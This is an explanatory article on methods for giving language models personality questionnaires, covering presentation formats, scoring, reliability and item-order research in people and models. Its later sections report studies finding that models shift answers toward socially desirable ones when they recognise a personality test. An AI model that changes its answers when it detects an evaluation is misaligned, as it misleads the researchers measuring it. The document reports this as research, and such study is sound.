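# Giving language models personality items one at a time or as a whole questionnaire

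## What are the ways to give a language model a personality questionnaire?

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements about a person, each with a fixed scale of answers. Psychologists developed such questionnaires for people, who rate how well each statement fits them. Researchers now also give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* and found that most studies of models' personalities rely on questionnaires, and that their results disagree even for the same model. They attribute this disagreement to the variety of assessment methods.

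Researchers give language models personality questionnaires for two purposes. Some want to describe the answers a model gives by default, when nobody has told it whom to imitate. Others give the model a persona, which is a description of a person, and want it to answer as that person would, for example to stand in for human respondents in a survey. Both groups can ask each question in a fresh conversation, ask the questions one after another in the same conversation, or paste the whole questionnaire into a single prompt.

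### Items, traits and scores

Most of these studies measure the Big Five, a set of broad traits that psychologists use to describe personality. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) define the traits in *Who is ChatGPT?*. People high in openness to experience are creative, willing to try new things, and drawn to art and unusual ideas. Conscientious people are organised and dependable. Extraverts are outgoing and draw energy from company, and agreeable people are compassionate and cooperative. People high in neuroticism are prone to anxiety, anger and low mood.

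The questionnaires vary in length. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 items, each a statement with an answer scale, and the IPIP-NEO has 300. *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006) introduced a short form with 20 items, four for each trait. A typical BFI item is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the respondent picks a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

Some items run the other way, so that agreement indicates less of the trait. Psychologists call them reverse-keyed. The International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of questionnaire items, marks each of its items with a plus or a minus for this purpose, and IPIP lists four such items for Extraversion in a short questionnaire called the Mini-IPIP6. Here they are with a set of invented answers, on a scale from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate):

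| Item | Keying | Answer | Value after rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party. | + | 4 | 4 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties. | + | 5 | 5 |
| Don't talk a lot. | − | 2 | 4 |
| Keep in the background. | − | 3 | 3 |

Plus-keyed answers keep their value. For a minus-keyed item, the scorer subtracts the answer from 6, so 2 becomes 4 and 3 stays 3. Under the official IPIP instructions, the scorer then adds the values, which gives 16. Dividing by the number of items gives a trait score of 4.0, on the same 1-to-5 scale as the answers. Huang and colleagues average the BFI this way, as do Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) in *CAPE*. The scoring page for the *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)* also uses the average, but on a seven-point scale, where a 7 on a reverse-keyed item becomes a 1, a 6 becomes a 2, and so on.

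Reverse keying reduces the effect of a respondent's tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item states. If someone answers 4 to all four Extraversion items, two of which are minus-keyed, the rescored values are 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the trait score is 3.0, the midpoint of the scale. Without the minus-keyed items, the same habit would have produced a score of 4.0 and made the respondent look extraverted. The tendency cancels out completely only when a trait has equal numbers of plus-keyed and minus-keyed items.

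It does not correct for social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that other people approve of, because a respondent with that bias agrees with the flattering items and disagrees with the unflattering ones. Language models seem to show a lot of this bias. Huang and colleagues gave several models a 21-item "lying" scale, which psychologists use to detect people who present themselves too favourably. GPT-4 scored 18.0 on average, while the human comparison group scored about 7.

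A trait score also presupposes that the items behind it belong together. Internal consistency is the term for how strongly the answers to a trait's items vary together, and researchers usually summarise it with Cronbach's alpha. For a trait with k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the summed score)

The variances are calculated across many completed questionnaires. If the items vary independently, the variance of the summed score equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If all the items rise and fall together by the same amount, alpha is 1.

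Researchers studying people get many completed questionnaires by testing many people. With a single language model, they have to create the variation themselves. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) combined short biographies with different wordings of the instructions, which gave 1,250 response sets for each model. They also warn against reading too much into reliability. A model may answer questions about agreeableness consistently without behaving agreeably in other tasks, so validity needs separate evidence.

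### Answering an item without having met the others

A language model computes an answer from its parameters, which training has fixed in advance, and from its context, which is all the text available to it at that moment. Filling in a questionnaire leaves the parameters as they were. When the researcher opens a fresh context, the earlier items and answers are gone. (Some chatbot products copy notes from old conversations into new ones, but most researchers work through a programming interface, or API, where a call contains only the text they send.)

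In one condition, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) sends the questionnaire and a later behavioural task to the same model, with the same settings, as independent API calls, so the model does the task without access to its questionnaire answers.

A model can answer the tenth item of a questionnaire as if it were the only one. A person can't, because by then she has read the first nine, may have noticed that several of them concern parties, and roughly remembers her answers. The BFI may well have been in the model's training data, but the model has no record of the earlier items and answers from this sitting.

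### The three presentations

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package for running questionnaires on language models and distinguishes three ways of presenting the items. In single-item presentation, each item goes into a new context, without the other items or their answers. In sequential presentation, the items follow one another in the same conversation, and the earlier items and answers stay in the context. In battery presentation, one prompt contains all the items, and the model answers them in one response.

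The examples here use three of the Extraversion items above: A ("Am the life of the party"), B ("Don't talk a lot") and C ("Keep in the background"). The instructions can be the same for every method. The standard IPIP wording asks respondents to describe themselves as they are now, not as they would like to be, and explains the five-point scale.

| Presentation | Call | Text in the context | Text the model produces |
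|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item | 1 | Instructions, A | Answer to A |
| | 2 | Instructions, B | Answer to B |
| | 3 | Instructions, C | Answer to C |
| Sequential | 1 | Instructions, A | Answer to A |
| | 2 | Instructions, A, answer to A, B | Answer to B |
| | 3 | Instructions, A, answer to A, B, answer to B, C | Answer to C |
| Battery | 1 | Instructions, A, B, C | Answers to A, B and C |

Suppose the model answers 4 to "Am the life of the party". In single-item presentation, that answer can't affect its response to "Don't talk a lot", because the two items never share a context. In sequential presentation, the 4 is in the context when the model answers "Don't talk a lot", and a high answer would seem inconsistent with it. In a battery, the context also includes later items, such as "Don't talk a lot" and "Keep in the background", before the model gives its first answer.

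Researchers can also split a long questionnaire into batches and give the model one batch per prompt. The batch size is the number of items in each prompt. Answers can influence each other within a batch but not across batches.

The differences become exact when written as probabilities. Let q₁ to qₙ be the items, in the order in which the researcher presents them, and r₁ to rₙ the answers. The instructions and any persona are part of every prompt, so the notation leaves them out. The probability that the model returns a particular full set of answers is, for single-item presentation,

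p(r₁ | q₁) × p(r₂ | q₂) × … × p(rₙ | qₙ)

Each factor contains one item and nothing else. Rearranging the questionnaire cannot change it. For sequential presentation, the probability is a product over i = 1 to n of

p(rᵢ | q₁, …, qᵢ, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

so each answer depends on the items up to that point and on the answers already given. Sandhan and colleagues express the same thing with a function, rₜ = f(qₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where H is the history of earlier questions and responses. For battery presentation, the factors are

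p(rᵢ | q₁, …, qₙ, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Every factor now includes all n items and any earlier answers. The earlier answers appear even though the model replies only once, because a language model writes its response from left to right and each new piece of text depends on what it has already written. In a battery, the answer to item 1 is therefore fixed before the model produces the answer to item 2.

Researchers can measure a factor such as p(rᵢ | qᵢ) in two ways. Serapio-García and colleagues took the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers as continuations of the prompt, and ranked them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) instead sampled each model's answer to each BFI item 30 times, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. The spread of the 30 answers estimates the distribution.

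Joint administration, meaning either sequential or battery presentation, bundles together changes that a researcher might want to keep apart:

- Other items become visible.
- The model's own earlier answers become visible.
- In a battery, the model also produces many answers in one response, usually in a more complicated format.

If trait scores differ between single-item and battery presentation, then, the difference alone does not tell us which of these changes caused it.

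Single-item and sequential presentation are identical for the first item, since both reduce to p(r₁ | q₁). A battery differs from both at that point only in showing the other items and in its response format, because there are no earlier answers yet. At the last item, sequential and battery presentation both include all the items and all the previous answers in the context, though in a different layout.

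### What each presentation costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the cost depends mostly on the number of tokens. Let P be the number of tokens in the fixed part of the prompt (the instructions, the scale and any persona), and let a be the number of tokens in one item and its answer.

Single-item presentation needs n calls, each with the fixed prompt and one item, so the input is n(P + a). A battery needs the fixed prompt only once and comes to P + na. In sequential presentation, call number i carries the fixed prompt and i items, or P + ia tokens. Adding up the calls from 1 to n gives

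nP + a × n(n + 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of items, because the model receives the first item n times, the second n − 1 times, and so on. All three formulas slightly overestimate the input because they include the answer to the current item, which the model has not yet given.

Kreutner and colleagues published the token counts and running times below. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, 16 survey questions under personas drawn from real respondents. The token counts are for one persona. The running times are for three runs of all 7,530 personas on two Nvidia H100 processors.

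| Presentation | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item | 16 | 4,288 | 288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Sequential | 16 | 8,216 | 288 | 9 h 29 min |
| Battery | 1 | 723 | 142 | 1 h 35 min |

Dividing the single-item total of 4,288 tokens by 16 gives P + a = 268. The sequential total is 3,928 tokens higher, and by the formulas this difference should equal 120a. So a is about 33 and P is about 235. With these values, the battery formula predicts roughly 760 input tokens, while Kreutner and colleagues measured 723.

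That fit is decent but partly lucky, because a battery prompt contains no answers, so a = 33 is too high for it. Going by the output column, each answer takes 18 tokens in single-item and sequential presentation, which leaves about 15 for each question and about 253 for the fixed prompt. On those numbers, the battery should need only about 490 input tokens. The other 230 or so probably come from its output instruction, which names a separate field for each of the 16 questions, while the other two presentations name just one. A cost estimate for a battery should therefore include the format instructions.

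The gap widens quickly with longer questionnaires. If P and a stayed at 235 and 33, the 44-item BFI would take about 1,700 input tokens as a battery, 11,800 as single items and 43,000 in sequence. One pass by one persona through the 300-item IPIP-NEO in sequence would take about 1.56 million tokens.

Token counts somewhat overstate the computation required, because the software stores its computations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way (prefix caching). Sequential presentation still took six times as long as the battery and nearly three times as long as single items, although it used fewer than twice as many input tokens as single items. One likely reason is that single-item calls can run in parallel, while each sequential call has to wait for the previous answer.

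### What researchers chose, and why

The battery's lower cost is one reason Kreutner and colleagues recommend it as the default for experiments with long personas. They add that researchers should first test whether it performs as well as the alternatives for their own model and task.

Huang and colleagues put all the items of a questionnaire into one prompt, shuffled because models are sensitive to question order, and ran each questionnaire ten times. This is whole-questionnaire presentation, even though the prompt tells the model to "score them one by one", because the prompt contains all the statements and the model returns the scores together. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* also gives all 44 items of the Big Five Inventory (BFI) in one block.

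Researchers who present items one at a time mostly want to keep the items from affecting each other. Serapio-García and colleagues also wanted to remove the error that comes from item order. *MindShift* (2025), which has models mark statements as true or false, drops the previous items each time to keep them from influencing the answer. *PTCBENCH* (2026) presents single items and randomizes the order of the five answer options, to guard against models favouring an option for its position in the list.

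The main reason to ask the questions in a conversation is realism. Sandhan and colleagues keep the history because earlier exchanges shape a model's replies in actual use. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, also asked questions one by one with the history included, and removed the history in a separate condition to measure its effect. They shuffled the questions 250 times. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) instead presents the items one after another in their original order, so that every model gets the same sequence. A fixed order makes the models comparable, but it doesn't show whether a different order would have changed the comparison.

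Small batteries can also be justified as more realistic. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) has models answer 68 items on work performance, engagement and attitudes to change, mainly in a single call, but also in three calls (grouped by questionnaire) and in twelve (one per subscale). It describes the twelve-call version as the closest to what a real respondent experiences when a questionnaire arrives as a series of short pages. The resemblance is limited because a person who turns the page still remembers the previous one, and I think this limit is unavoidable with separate calls.

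Several studies present the items in more than one way. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) gives a model one person's answers to 20 Big Five items and has it predict that person's answers to other questionnaires. The study normally asks for many predictions at once, but repeats the task with one question per prompt to check whether asking the questions together distorts the results. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives the model texts by the person it should imitate, and tests both a whole-questionnaire prompt and one prompt per item. The single prompt costs less to run, but a model with a limited context may ignore part of it or give less attention to each item. Comparing the two methods helps show whether poor results come from failing to capture the person or from difficulty with long prompts.

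## What happens when people answer personality items together?

People remember at least some of the items they have already answered. Researchers have studied how item order affects answers since the 1940s, according to Şahin (2021) in *Effect of Item Order on Certain Psychometric Properties*. Most of their experiments concern attitudes and opinions. *The Item Context Effect* argues that earlier items should have less effect on answers to personality items, because people's views of themselves are more stable than their attitudes.

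### How an earlier item can change a later answer

Psychologists call it assimilation when an answer moves towards what earlier items brought to mind, and contrast when it moves away. Suppose a woman recalls a lively evening while answering "Am the life of the party". If she still has that evening in mind at the next item, "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", she may agree more strongly than she otherwise would (assimilation). But if the first item made her think of her very outgoing sister, she may compare herself with her sister and agree less (contrast). In a large group, the two effects can cancel out in the mean and still change how the answers correlate.

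Question order can have a large effect on answers to general questions about life. In one experiment that Şahin reviews, people rated their happiness in general and their happiness with dating. The two ratings correlated at 0.16 when the general question came first and at 0.55 when the dating question did, probably because people who have just thought about dating use it to judge their lives as a whole. But Kaplan, Luchman and Mock (2013), also in Şahin's review, found a stronger link between general and specific satisfaction when the general questions came first.

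There are several accounts of why an answer would carry over to the next one:

- On the anchoring account, people with only a weak memory of the matter take an earlier answer as a starting point and adjust from it.
- People may wish to appear consistent. Someone who has just called herself the life of the party may be reluctant to agree with "Keep in the background", even if both are partly true of her.
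- Early items may bring a self-image to mind. People search their memories, form a picture of what they are like, and draw on it for the later items.

Anchoring and the wish to appear consistent both make a person's later answer more like the earlier one, even if the earlier one was mistaken. A later answer based on the person's self-image can avoid this, because that self-image may be more accurate than their first, hasty response.

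### Do items become more reliable later in a questionnaire?

Eric Knowles, a social psychologist, tested this in 1988. According to Şahin, Knowles made many forms of the same personality measure so that each item appeared in every position. In an ordinary questionnaire, the first and last items differ in wording as well as position, so either could explain a difference in answers. Rotating the items lets researchers compare answers to the same item at different positions.

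The mean score did not depend on an item's position, and position did not affect any particular kind of item differently from the rest. But reliability rose towards the end of the questionnaire, and later answers predicted the total score better than earlier ones. Knowles concluded that each answer leaves a "residue" that makes the following answers more reliable.

According to a passage by Kuang and Steinberg (2004) quoted in *Does Item Order or Context Matter?*, Steinberg (1994) showed that order also influences how strongly an item relates to the trait, and Knowles and Byers (1996) showed that it influences reliability. It remains open to dispute how general the rise is. Particular items may simply change when they follow particular others, and these local effects can look like a steady gain towards the end.

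The total score is also a flawed standard for judging an answer, because it consists of answers from the same sitting. A late answer that merely follows the general direction of the earlier ones will predict the total very well, whether or not it describes the person.

### Local independence

Most statistical models of questionnaires assume that a person's answers are unrelated once the trait is held fixed. This is local independence. Across a whole population, answers to two Extraversion items correlate because outgoing people tend to agree with both. Among people with exactly the same level of extraversion that reason is gone, and one answer should give no further information about the other. If θ is the trait level and x₁ and x₂ are the answers,

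p(x₁, x₂ | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) × p(x₂ | θ)

With carryover, the second factor becomes p(x₂ | θ, x₁), and the equation no longer holds.

Suppose 100 people have the same extraversion and can only agree or disagree with each item. Each person has a 60% chance of agreeing with "Am the life of the party" and a 60% chance of agreeing with "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". If the answers to the two items are independent, then on average 36 people agree with both, 16 with neither, and 48 with just one.

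Now suppose a quarter of them repeat their first answer without thinking about the second item. On average, 42 people agree with both items, 22 with neither and 36 with just one. Sixty people still agree with each item, so the mean doesn't change. But the correlation between the answers rises from 0 to 0.25, even though everyone in the group is equally extraverted.

The same thing happens in a population where extraversion varies. Suppose the correlation r between the two answers is 0.40 without carryover. For two items with equal variances, Cronbach's alpha is 2r/(1 + r), which gives 0.57. If a quarter of the people repeat their first answer, the correlation becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55, and alpha rises to 0.71.

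Despite that rise, which analysts would usually welcome, the score has become a slightly worse measure of extraversion, because the repeated answers add no new information. The correlation could also have reached 0.55 for a much better reason, if the first item had made people think and their second answer had then reflected their extraversion more accurately. The table compares the two possibilities, and all the figures are invented.

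| | Correlation between the answers | Alpha | Correlation of the two-item score with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence between items | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| A quarter of people repeat their first answer | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| The second answer is better informed | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The last column assumes that the items start out equally good, so that each correlates with the trait at √0.40, or 0.63. In the better-informed case, the second item's correlation with the trait has to rise to 0.87 for the two items to correlate at 0.55. The score's correlation with the trait is the sum of the two items' correlations with it, divided by √(2 + 2r), where r is the correlation between the items.

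Alpha is 0.71 in both cases. Nobody could tell from alpha alone whether the questionnaire had improved or deteriorated.

### Placing the items of a trait together or apart

If earlier answers influence later ones, answers to items about the same trait should agree more closely when those items are adjacent. Several researchers have tested this by giving one group a questionnaire with items grouped by trait and another group a questionnaire with the traits mixed.

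Hunt (2007), in *An Examination of the Effects of Item Grouping on Internal Consistency*, randomly assigned 204 students to two versions of a 24-item questionnaire on extraversion and conscientiousness. One version grouped the items by trait and the other alternated between the traits. Şahin used a 30-item scale on cyberloafing, which here means using the internet for other things during lectures. Of the 430 students in the analysis, 219 received the items grouped by type of activity and 211 received one mixed order in which no two neighbouring items measured the same type.

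| Study | Scale | Alpha, grouped | Alpha, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | Extraversion | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Hunt | Conscientiousness | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Şahin | Cyberloafing, mean of five types | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The differences are small. Hunt's extraversion items did better in the mixed form, and neither of Hunt's differences was statistically significant. But with 102 students per group, the test was unlikely to detect anything smaller than a rise from 0.80 to about 0.88, so the lack of significance is only weak evidence that grouping has no effect. In Şahin's data, all five types had a higher alpha in the grouped form, by 0.01 to 0.04.

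Some researchers found stronger effects outside personality testing. *Some Unfortunate Consequences of Non-Randomized, Grouped-Item Survey Administration in IS Research* used measures from information systems research to compare grouped items with items in a new random order for each person. Reliability differed significantly between the two formats, and the grouped format showed widespread anomalies that depended on item order.

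Placement can also change scores. Şahin's students reported more cyberloafing on the mixed form, with a mean total of 74.5 against 69.2, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Pawirosetiko (2022), in *Considering construct strength and personality differences on susceptibility to context effects*, also found that randomising a measure of communication anxiety inflated scores and that grouping lowered them, although people interpreted the content the same way. People high in conscientiousness or neuroticism reacted more strongly to the randomisation. This is a problem for personality research because the size of the order effect then depends on the traits that researchers want to measure.

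### Better informed or just repeating?

Knowles's result fits both explanations for why answers become more consistent. Later answers may be better informed because the earlier items made people think about themselves, or they may echo earlier answers. Studies of factor structure help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that account for the correlations among many items.

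*Discriminant Validity Where There Should Be None* (2014) provides the clearest evidence for echoing. It split an established single-trait scale into two arbitrary blocks and put unrelated items between them. The analysis produced two distinct factors, one for each block, although all the items measured the same trait. Better self-knowledge can't easily explain this, because a person who understands her own extraversion better should answer both blocks more accurately, and the items should still form one factor. The result makes sense if answers influence each other within a block and that influence fades across the gap.

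Şahin's data support the same conclusion. A factor model leaves part of every answer unexplained, and if the unexplained parts of two answers correlate, local independence has failed for that pair. Şahin calculated how much the model's chi-square, a measure of misfit, would fall if the model allowed such a correlation. In the grouped form, the largest reduction was 84.6, for the items in places 10 and 12. In the mixed form, the same items were in places 3 and 22, and the reduction was below 10. The mixed form also had a correlated pair, in places 27 and 28, with a reduction of 58.0. That reduction also fell below 10 when the items were far apart.

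That second pair consists of one item about sharing and one about accessing online content. Placing them side by side was enough to link their answers, even though they belong to different parts of the scale. Şahin also reports that the two forms failed a test of measurement invariance, which checks whether the items relate to the underlying factors in the same way in both groups. The failure is harder to interpret because the model fitted poorly in each group separately.

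*Proximity of Items Does Not Necessarily Affect Their Correlation* looked for the same influence between neighbouring items in personality inventories and did not find it. The authors had expected a strong effect that would fade quickly with distance. In their two studies, with 742 and 205 respondents, every respondent received the items in a different random order, so the same two items were close together for some people and far apart for others. This design tests proximity better than Şahin's, which compared only two fixed orders.

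In *The Effects of Re-Framing and Respondent Personality on Psychometric Outcomes* (Babcock, 2018), 300 people completed 16 personality scales online. Correlations between neighbouring items were weaker when the second item switched to a different context or factor. But items on different factors are likely to correlate less wherever they appear in the questionnaire, so this is weak evidence of carryover from one answer to the next.

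*The Item Context Effect* is the largest of these studies, with four experiments and 4,895 people. Before answering target items from two short personality questionnaires, participants answered unrelated items, items keyed in the same direction, items keyed in the opposite direction, or no other items. The answers and the correlations within each scale barely differed between the groups. The authors conclude that researchers "need not worry too much" about order, but they also report that measurement invariance did not hold across the groups, which casts some doubt on that advice.

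None of these experiments removes a person's memory of the earlier items. Hetzel (2013), in *Effekte des Itempool-Präsentationsformats*, a thesis from Vienna, came closer by changing how much people could see. He gave 392 people a Big Five questionnaire online as a list, as one item per page with no way back, or as cards to sort into columns. The mean scores were the same in all three formats. Answers from the one-item format fitted the Rasch model slightly better than answers from the other two. This model predicts each answer from only the person's trait level and the item's difficulty, and it assumes local independence. The better fit is what one would expect if hiding earlier answers reduces carryover.

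For established personality scales, carryover in people is usually weak, and where it does appear, the evidence for echoing is stronger than the evidence for insight. Showing insight would require a standard from outside the questionnaire, such as ratings by friends. If later answers are better informed, they should agree more closely with the friends' ratings, and repetition alone would not improve that agreement. Sandhan and colleagues have since tested whether item order changes language models' answers.

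## Do trait scores change with the number of items in a prompt?

Researchers can give a language model a single item in a fresh context and then add items step by step. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, using eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between 2022 and 2024. With more items in the prompt, the models' trait scores moved towards the socially desirable end. The models scored higher on extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism.

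Salecha and colleagues used a questionnaire of 100 Big Five items from the International Personality Item Pool, with a five-point answer scale. They split it into batches and opened a new chat session for each batch, so one pass takes 100 sessions at a batch size of 1 and five at a batch size of 20. They ran 30 trials. The instructions resembled those for human respondents, but also told the model to return exactly as many numbers as there were items.

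### GPT-4 with one item and with twenty

GPT-4's neuroticism score was 2.87, close to the scale's midpoint of 3, when each prompt contained one item. It fell to 2.02 when each prompt contained 20 items, while scores on the other four traits rose by about 0.75 points. The average shift across all five traits was about 0.8 points, which Salecha and colleagues convert to 1.20 human standard deviations.

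Going from one item per prompt to ten shifted trait scores by an average of 0.71 points, or 1.06 standard deviations, far more than going from ten to twenty did.

This is a problem for researchers who choose a batch size for practical reasons. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes an attempt to send all 120 items of a Big Five questionnaire in a single request. A DeepSeek model returned only about 50 answers, and ChatGPT returned at most 101. The researchers then divided the questionnaire into six groups of 20, after which no answers were missing. But if their models behaved like GPT-4, groups of five would have given different trait scores than groups of 20.

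### From points to percentiles

A human standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other on a trait. Dividing a model's shift by it shows whether the shift is large by the standards of human personality:

shift in standard deviations = shift in points / human standard deviation

GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, a drop of 0.85 points. Salecha and colleagues report this as 1.10 human standard deviations, so the standard deviation they used must be about 0.85 / 1.10 = 0.77 points. If human scores follow a normal distribution, a drop of this size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 14th.

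The answer depends on the human sample. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* uses a sample with a mean neuroticism of 3.04 and a standard deviation of 0.88. By those norms, GPT-4's fall is 0.97 standard deviations, from the 42nd percentile to the 12th. (These norms come from the BFI, which is a different questionnaire, so the comparison is rough.)

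In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Salecha compares the effect to talking with an average person who, after five questions, is suddenly in the 90th percentile for extraversion. This somewhat overstates the effect. The 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, while GPT-4's four desirable traits rose by an average of 1.22 standard deviations, and that was with 20 items. If extraversion rose by the typical 0.75 points, the second sample's standard deviation of 0.90 for that trait would put the model at about the 80th percentile. That would still be a very large change for a person who was only given more questions at once.

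### The other models

For the comparison across models, Salecha and colleagues used batch sizes of 1 and 10. The table gives the average absolute difference over the five traits.

| Model | Shift in points | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.26 | 0.36 |
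| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 0.67 | 0.98 |

Within each company's models, the scores of larger or more recent models shifted more. Llama 3's scores shifted more than five times as much as Llama 2's. But the trend does not hold across companies, since Claude 3 Opus came out a year after GPT-4 and its scores shifted much less. The evidence for the trend within companies also comes from only three model families, because the study included only one Google model.

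An absolute difference doesn't show the direction of a change, so a model whose scores varied randomly between the two conditions would also get a value above zero. This hardly matters for GPT-4 and Llama 3. For Llama 2, whose difference is 0.12 points, the table alone is weak evidence of a desirability bias, although Salecha and colleagues report that every model they tested showed one.

### Do the models recognise a personality test?

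Salecha and colleagues suggest that a model infers from the items that it is taking a personality test, and changes its answers as a result. A single item, such as "Don't talk a lot", could come from many kinds of text, but several in a row with a scale from 1 to 5 look like a personality questionnaire. In the Stanford HAI interview, Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, says that the models "catch on". He suspects that they encountered this behaviour in their training data, and that the last stage of training, which uses people's ratings of answers, reinforced it.

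Two experiments support the explanation. In the first, Salecha and colleagues showed each model five randomly chosen items and asked where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. The researchers conclude that recognition and bias seem to be correlated.

Recognising the test is only loosely related to the size of the shift, though. GPT-3.5 recognised the test less often than PaLM 2 but shifted more (0.48 against 0.36 standard deviations). Claude 3 recognised the test as well as GPT-4 did, yet even Opus, the larger Claude model, shifted by only 0.62. More capable models may also be better at both recognising tests and keeping track of many items in a prompt, so recognition and the size of the shift could rise together without one causing the other. And a model that can name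 the source of some items when a researcher asks may not have used that knowledge while answering them.

The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, then gave it just one item. Its answers shifted in the desirable direction about as much as when it received five items without being told about the survey. The context contained no other items or answers that could have caused this shift, so telling the model about the survey was enough to change its answers.

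This knowledge may not be what causes the batch-size effect. A larger batch gives the model more hints about the test, but it also shows the model more items and more of its own answers. An early answer in the desirable direction could make later answers more desirable too (consistency pressure), whether or not the model recognises the questionnaire. GPT-4 already recognised the test over 90% of the time with five items, yet its scores still changed a little between ten and twenty items. Recognition may have become more certain, but something else could equally have contributed.

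*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gives some independent support for the idea that models respond to hints about what a test measures. When the items in a 40-item questionnaire about personal values were reworded to contain fewer explicit cues to the value being measured, the models' answers to items about the same value became less consistent. However, these hints were in the wording of the items, and the study doesn't show how many items a model needs to see before it picks up on them.

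### Rewording and rearranging the items

A tendency to agree with every statement could also change trait scores if it became stronger in larger batches. To test this, Salecha and colleagues wrote one version of the questionnaire with only positively keyed items and another with only reverse-keyed items, using negations. A stronger tendency to agree would raise trait scores in the first version and lower them in the second, whereas a stronger social desirability bias would move a trait's score in the same direction in both.

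| Version given to GPT-4 | Average shift in points | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mix of items | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| All positively keyed | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| All reverse-keyed | 0.37 | 0.54 |

Scores on both versions moved in the desirable direction, so agreement can't be the whole explanation. It could still account for part of the shift, since scores on the reverse-keyed version moved only half as far. But the standard questionnaire, which contains both kinds of items, shifted by 0.81 points, more than it should have if each kind contributed separately. In that case, a half-and-half mix should shift by about (0.76 + 0.37) / 2 = 0.57 points, and no mix should shift by more than 0.76.

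So the reverse-keyed version may have moved less because of its negations, and probably not because of the keying alone. A statement such as "I am not someone who avoids parties" is harder to interpret, and may look less like a typical questionnaire item. Salecha and colleagues point out that reverse-keyed items also behave differently in research on people, where they tend to form separate factors. They recommend reverse-keyed items as the simplest remedy because these cut the bias by about half, but it's not clear that a score from 100 negated statements is otherwise as good.

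They also paraphrased the items by hand, in case the models were reproducing answers to sentences from their training data. The bias stayed about the same, so memory of the exact wording is an unlikely cause. The paraphrased items are still easy to recognise as a personality test, though.

The order of the items made little difference either, whether the researchers kept the original order, shuffled the items within each trait, or shuffled all of them. The bias also persisted when they varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1.2.

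A standard reliability check would not have flagged any of this. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.8 for each trait and above 0.93 for all 100 items together. Alpha can be that high even though the items measure five different traits, because it rises with the number of items. With 100 items, an average correlation of about 0.12 between them is enough to reach 0.93, and a shared tendency towards desirable answers could produce that correlation.

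### Are the single-item scores neutral?

Scores near the midpoint can have causes other than the model's personality. A difference between single-item and batch scores therefore doesn't establish that single items measure the model's real personality and larger batches distort it.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models the 300-item IPIP-NEO, with each item in a fresh context. They describe an answer x with a simple model. Leaving out random noise, and with 3 as the midpoint of the scale, it is

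x = 3 + k(θ − 3) + b

where θ is the trait level, k is +1 for a positively keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and b is the respondent's tendency to favour one end of the scale (directional response bias). The trait moves the answers to the two kinds of items in opposite directions, and the response bias moves them in the same direction.

Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with a trait's positively keyed items agreed less with its reverse-keyed items (correlations from −0.69 to −0.82). Models that agreed more with the positively keyed items also tended to agree more with the reverse-keyed ones (0.61 to 0.81). Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, but only 9–16% of the variation between people. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint.

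If a model answers 4 to every item when it sees the items alone, its trait score on a balanced questionnaire is 3.0, because half the items are reverse-scored and the answers cancel out. The score looks like an average personality even though the model has ignored what the items say. If the model instead sees "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" and "Don't talk a lot" in the same prompt and answers 4 and 2, the trait score is 4.0. The score is higher only because the model no longer agrees with the second item.

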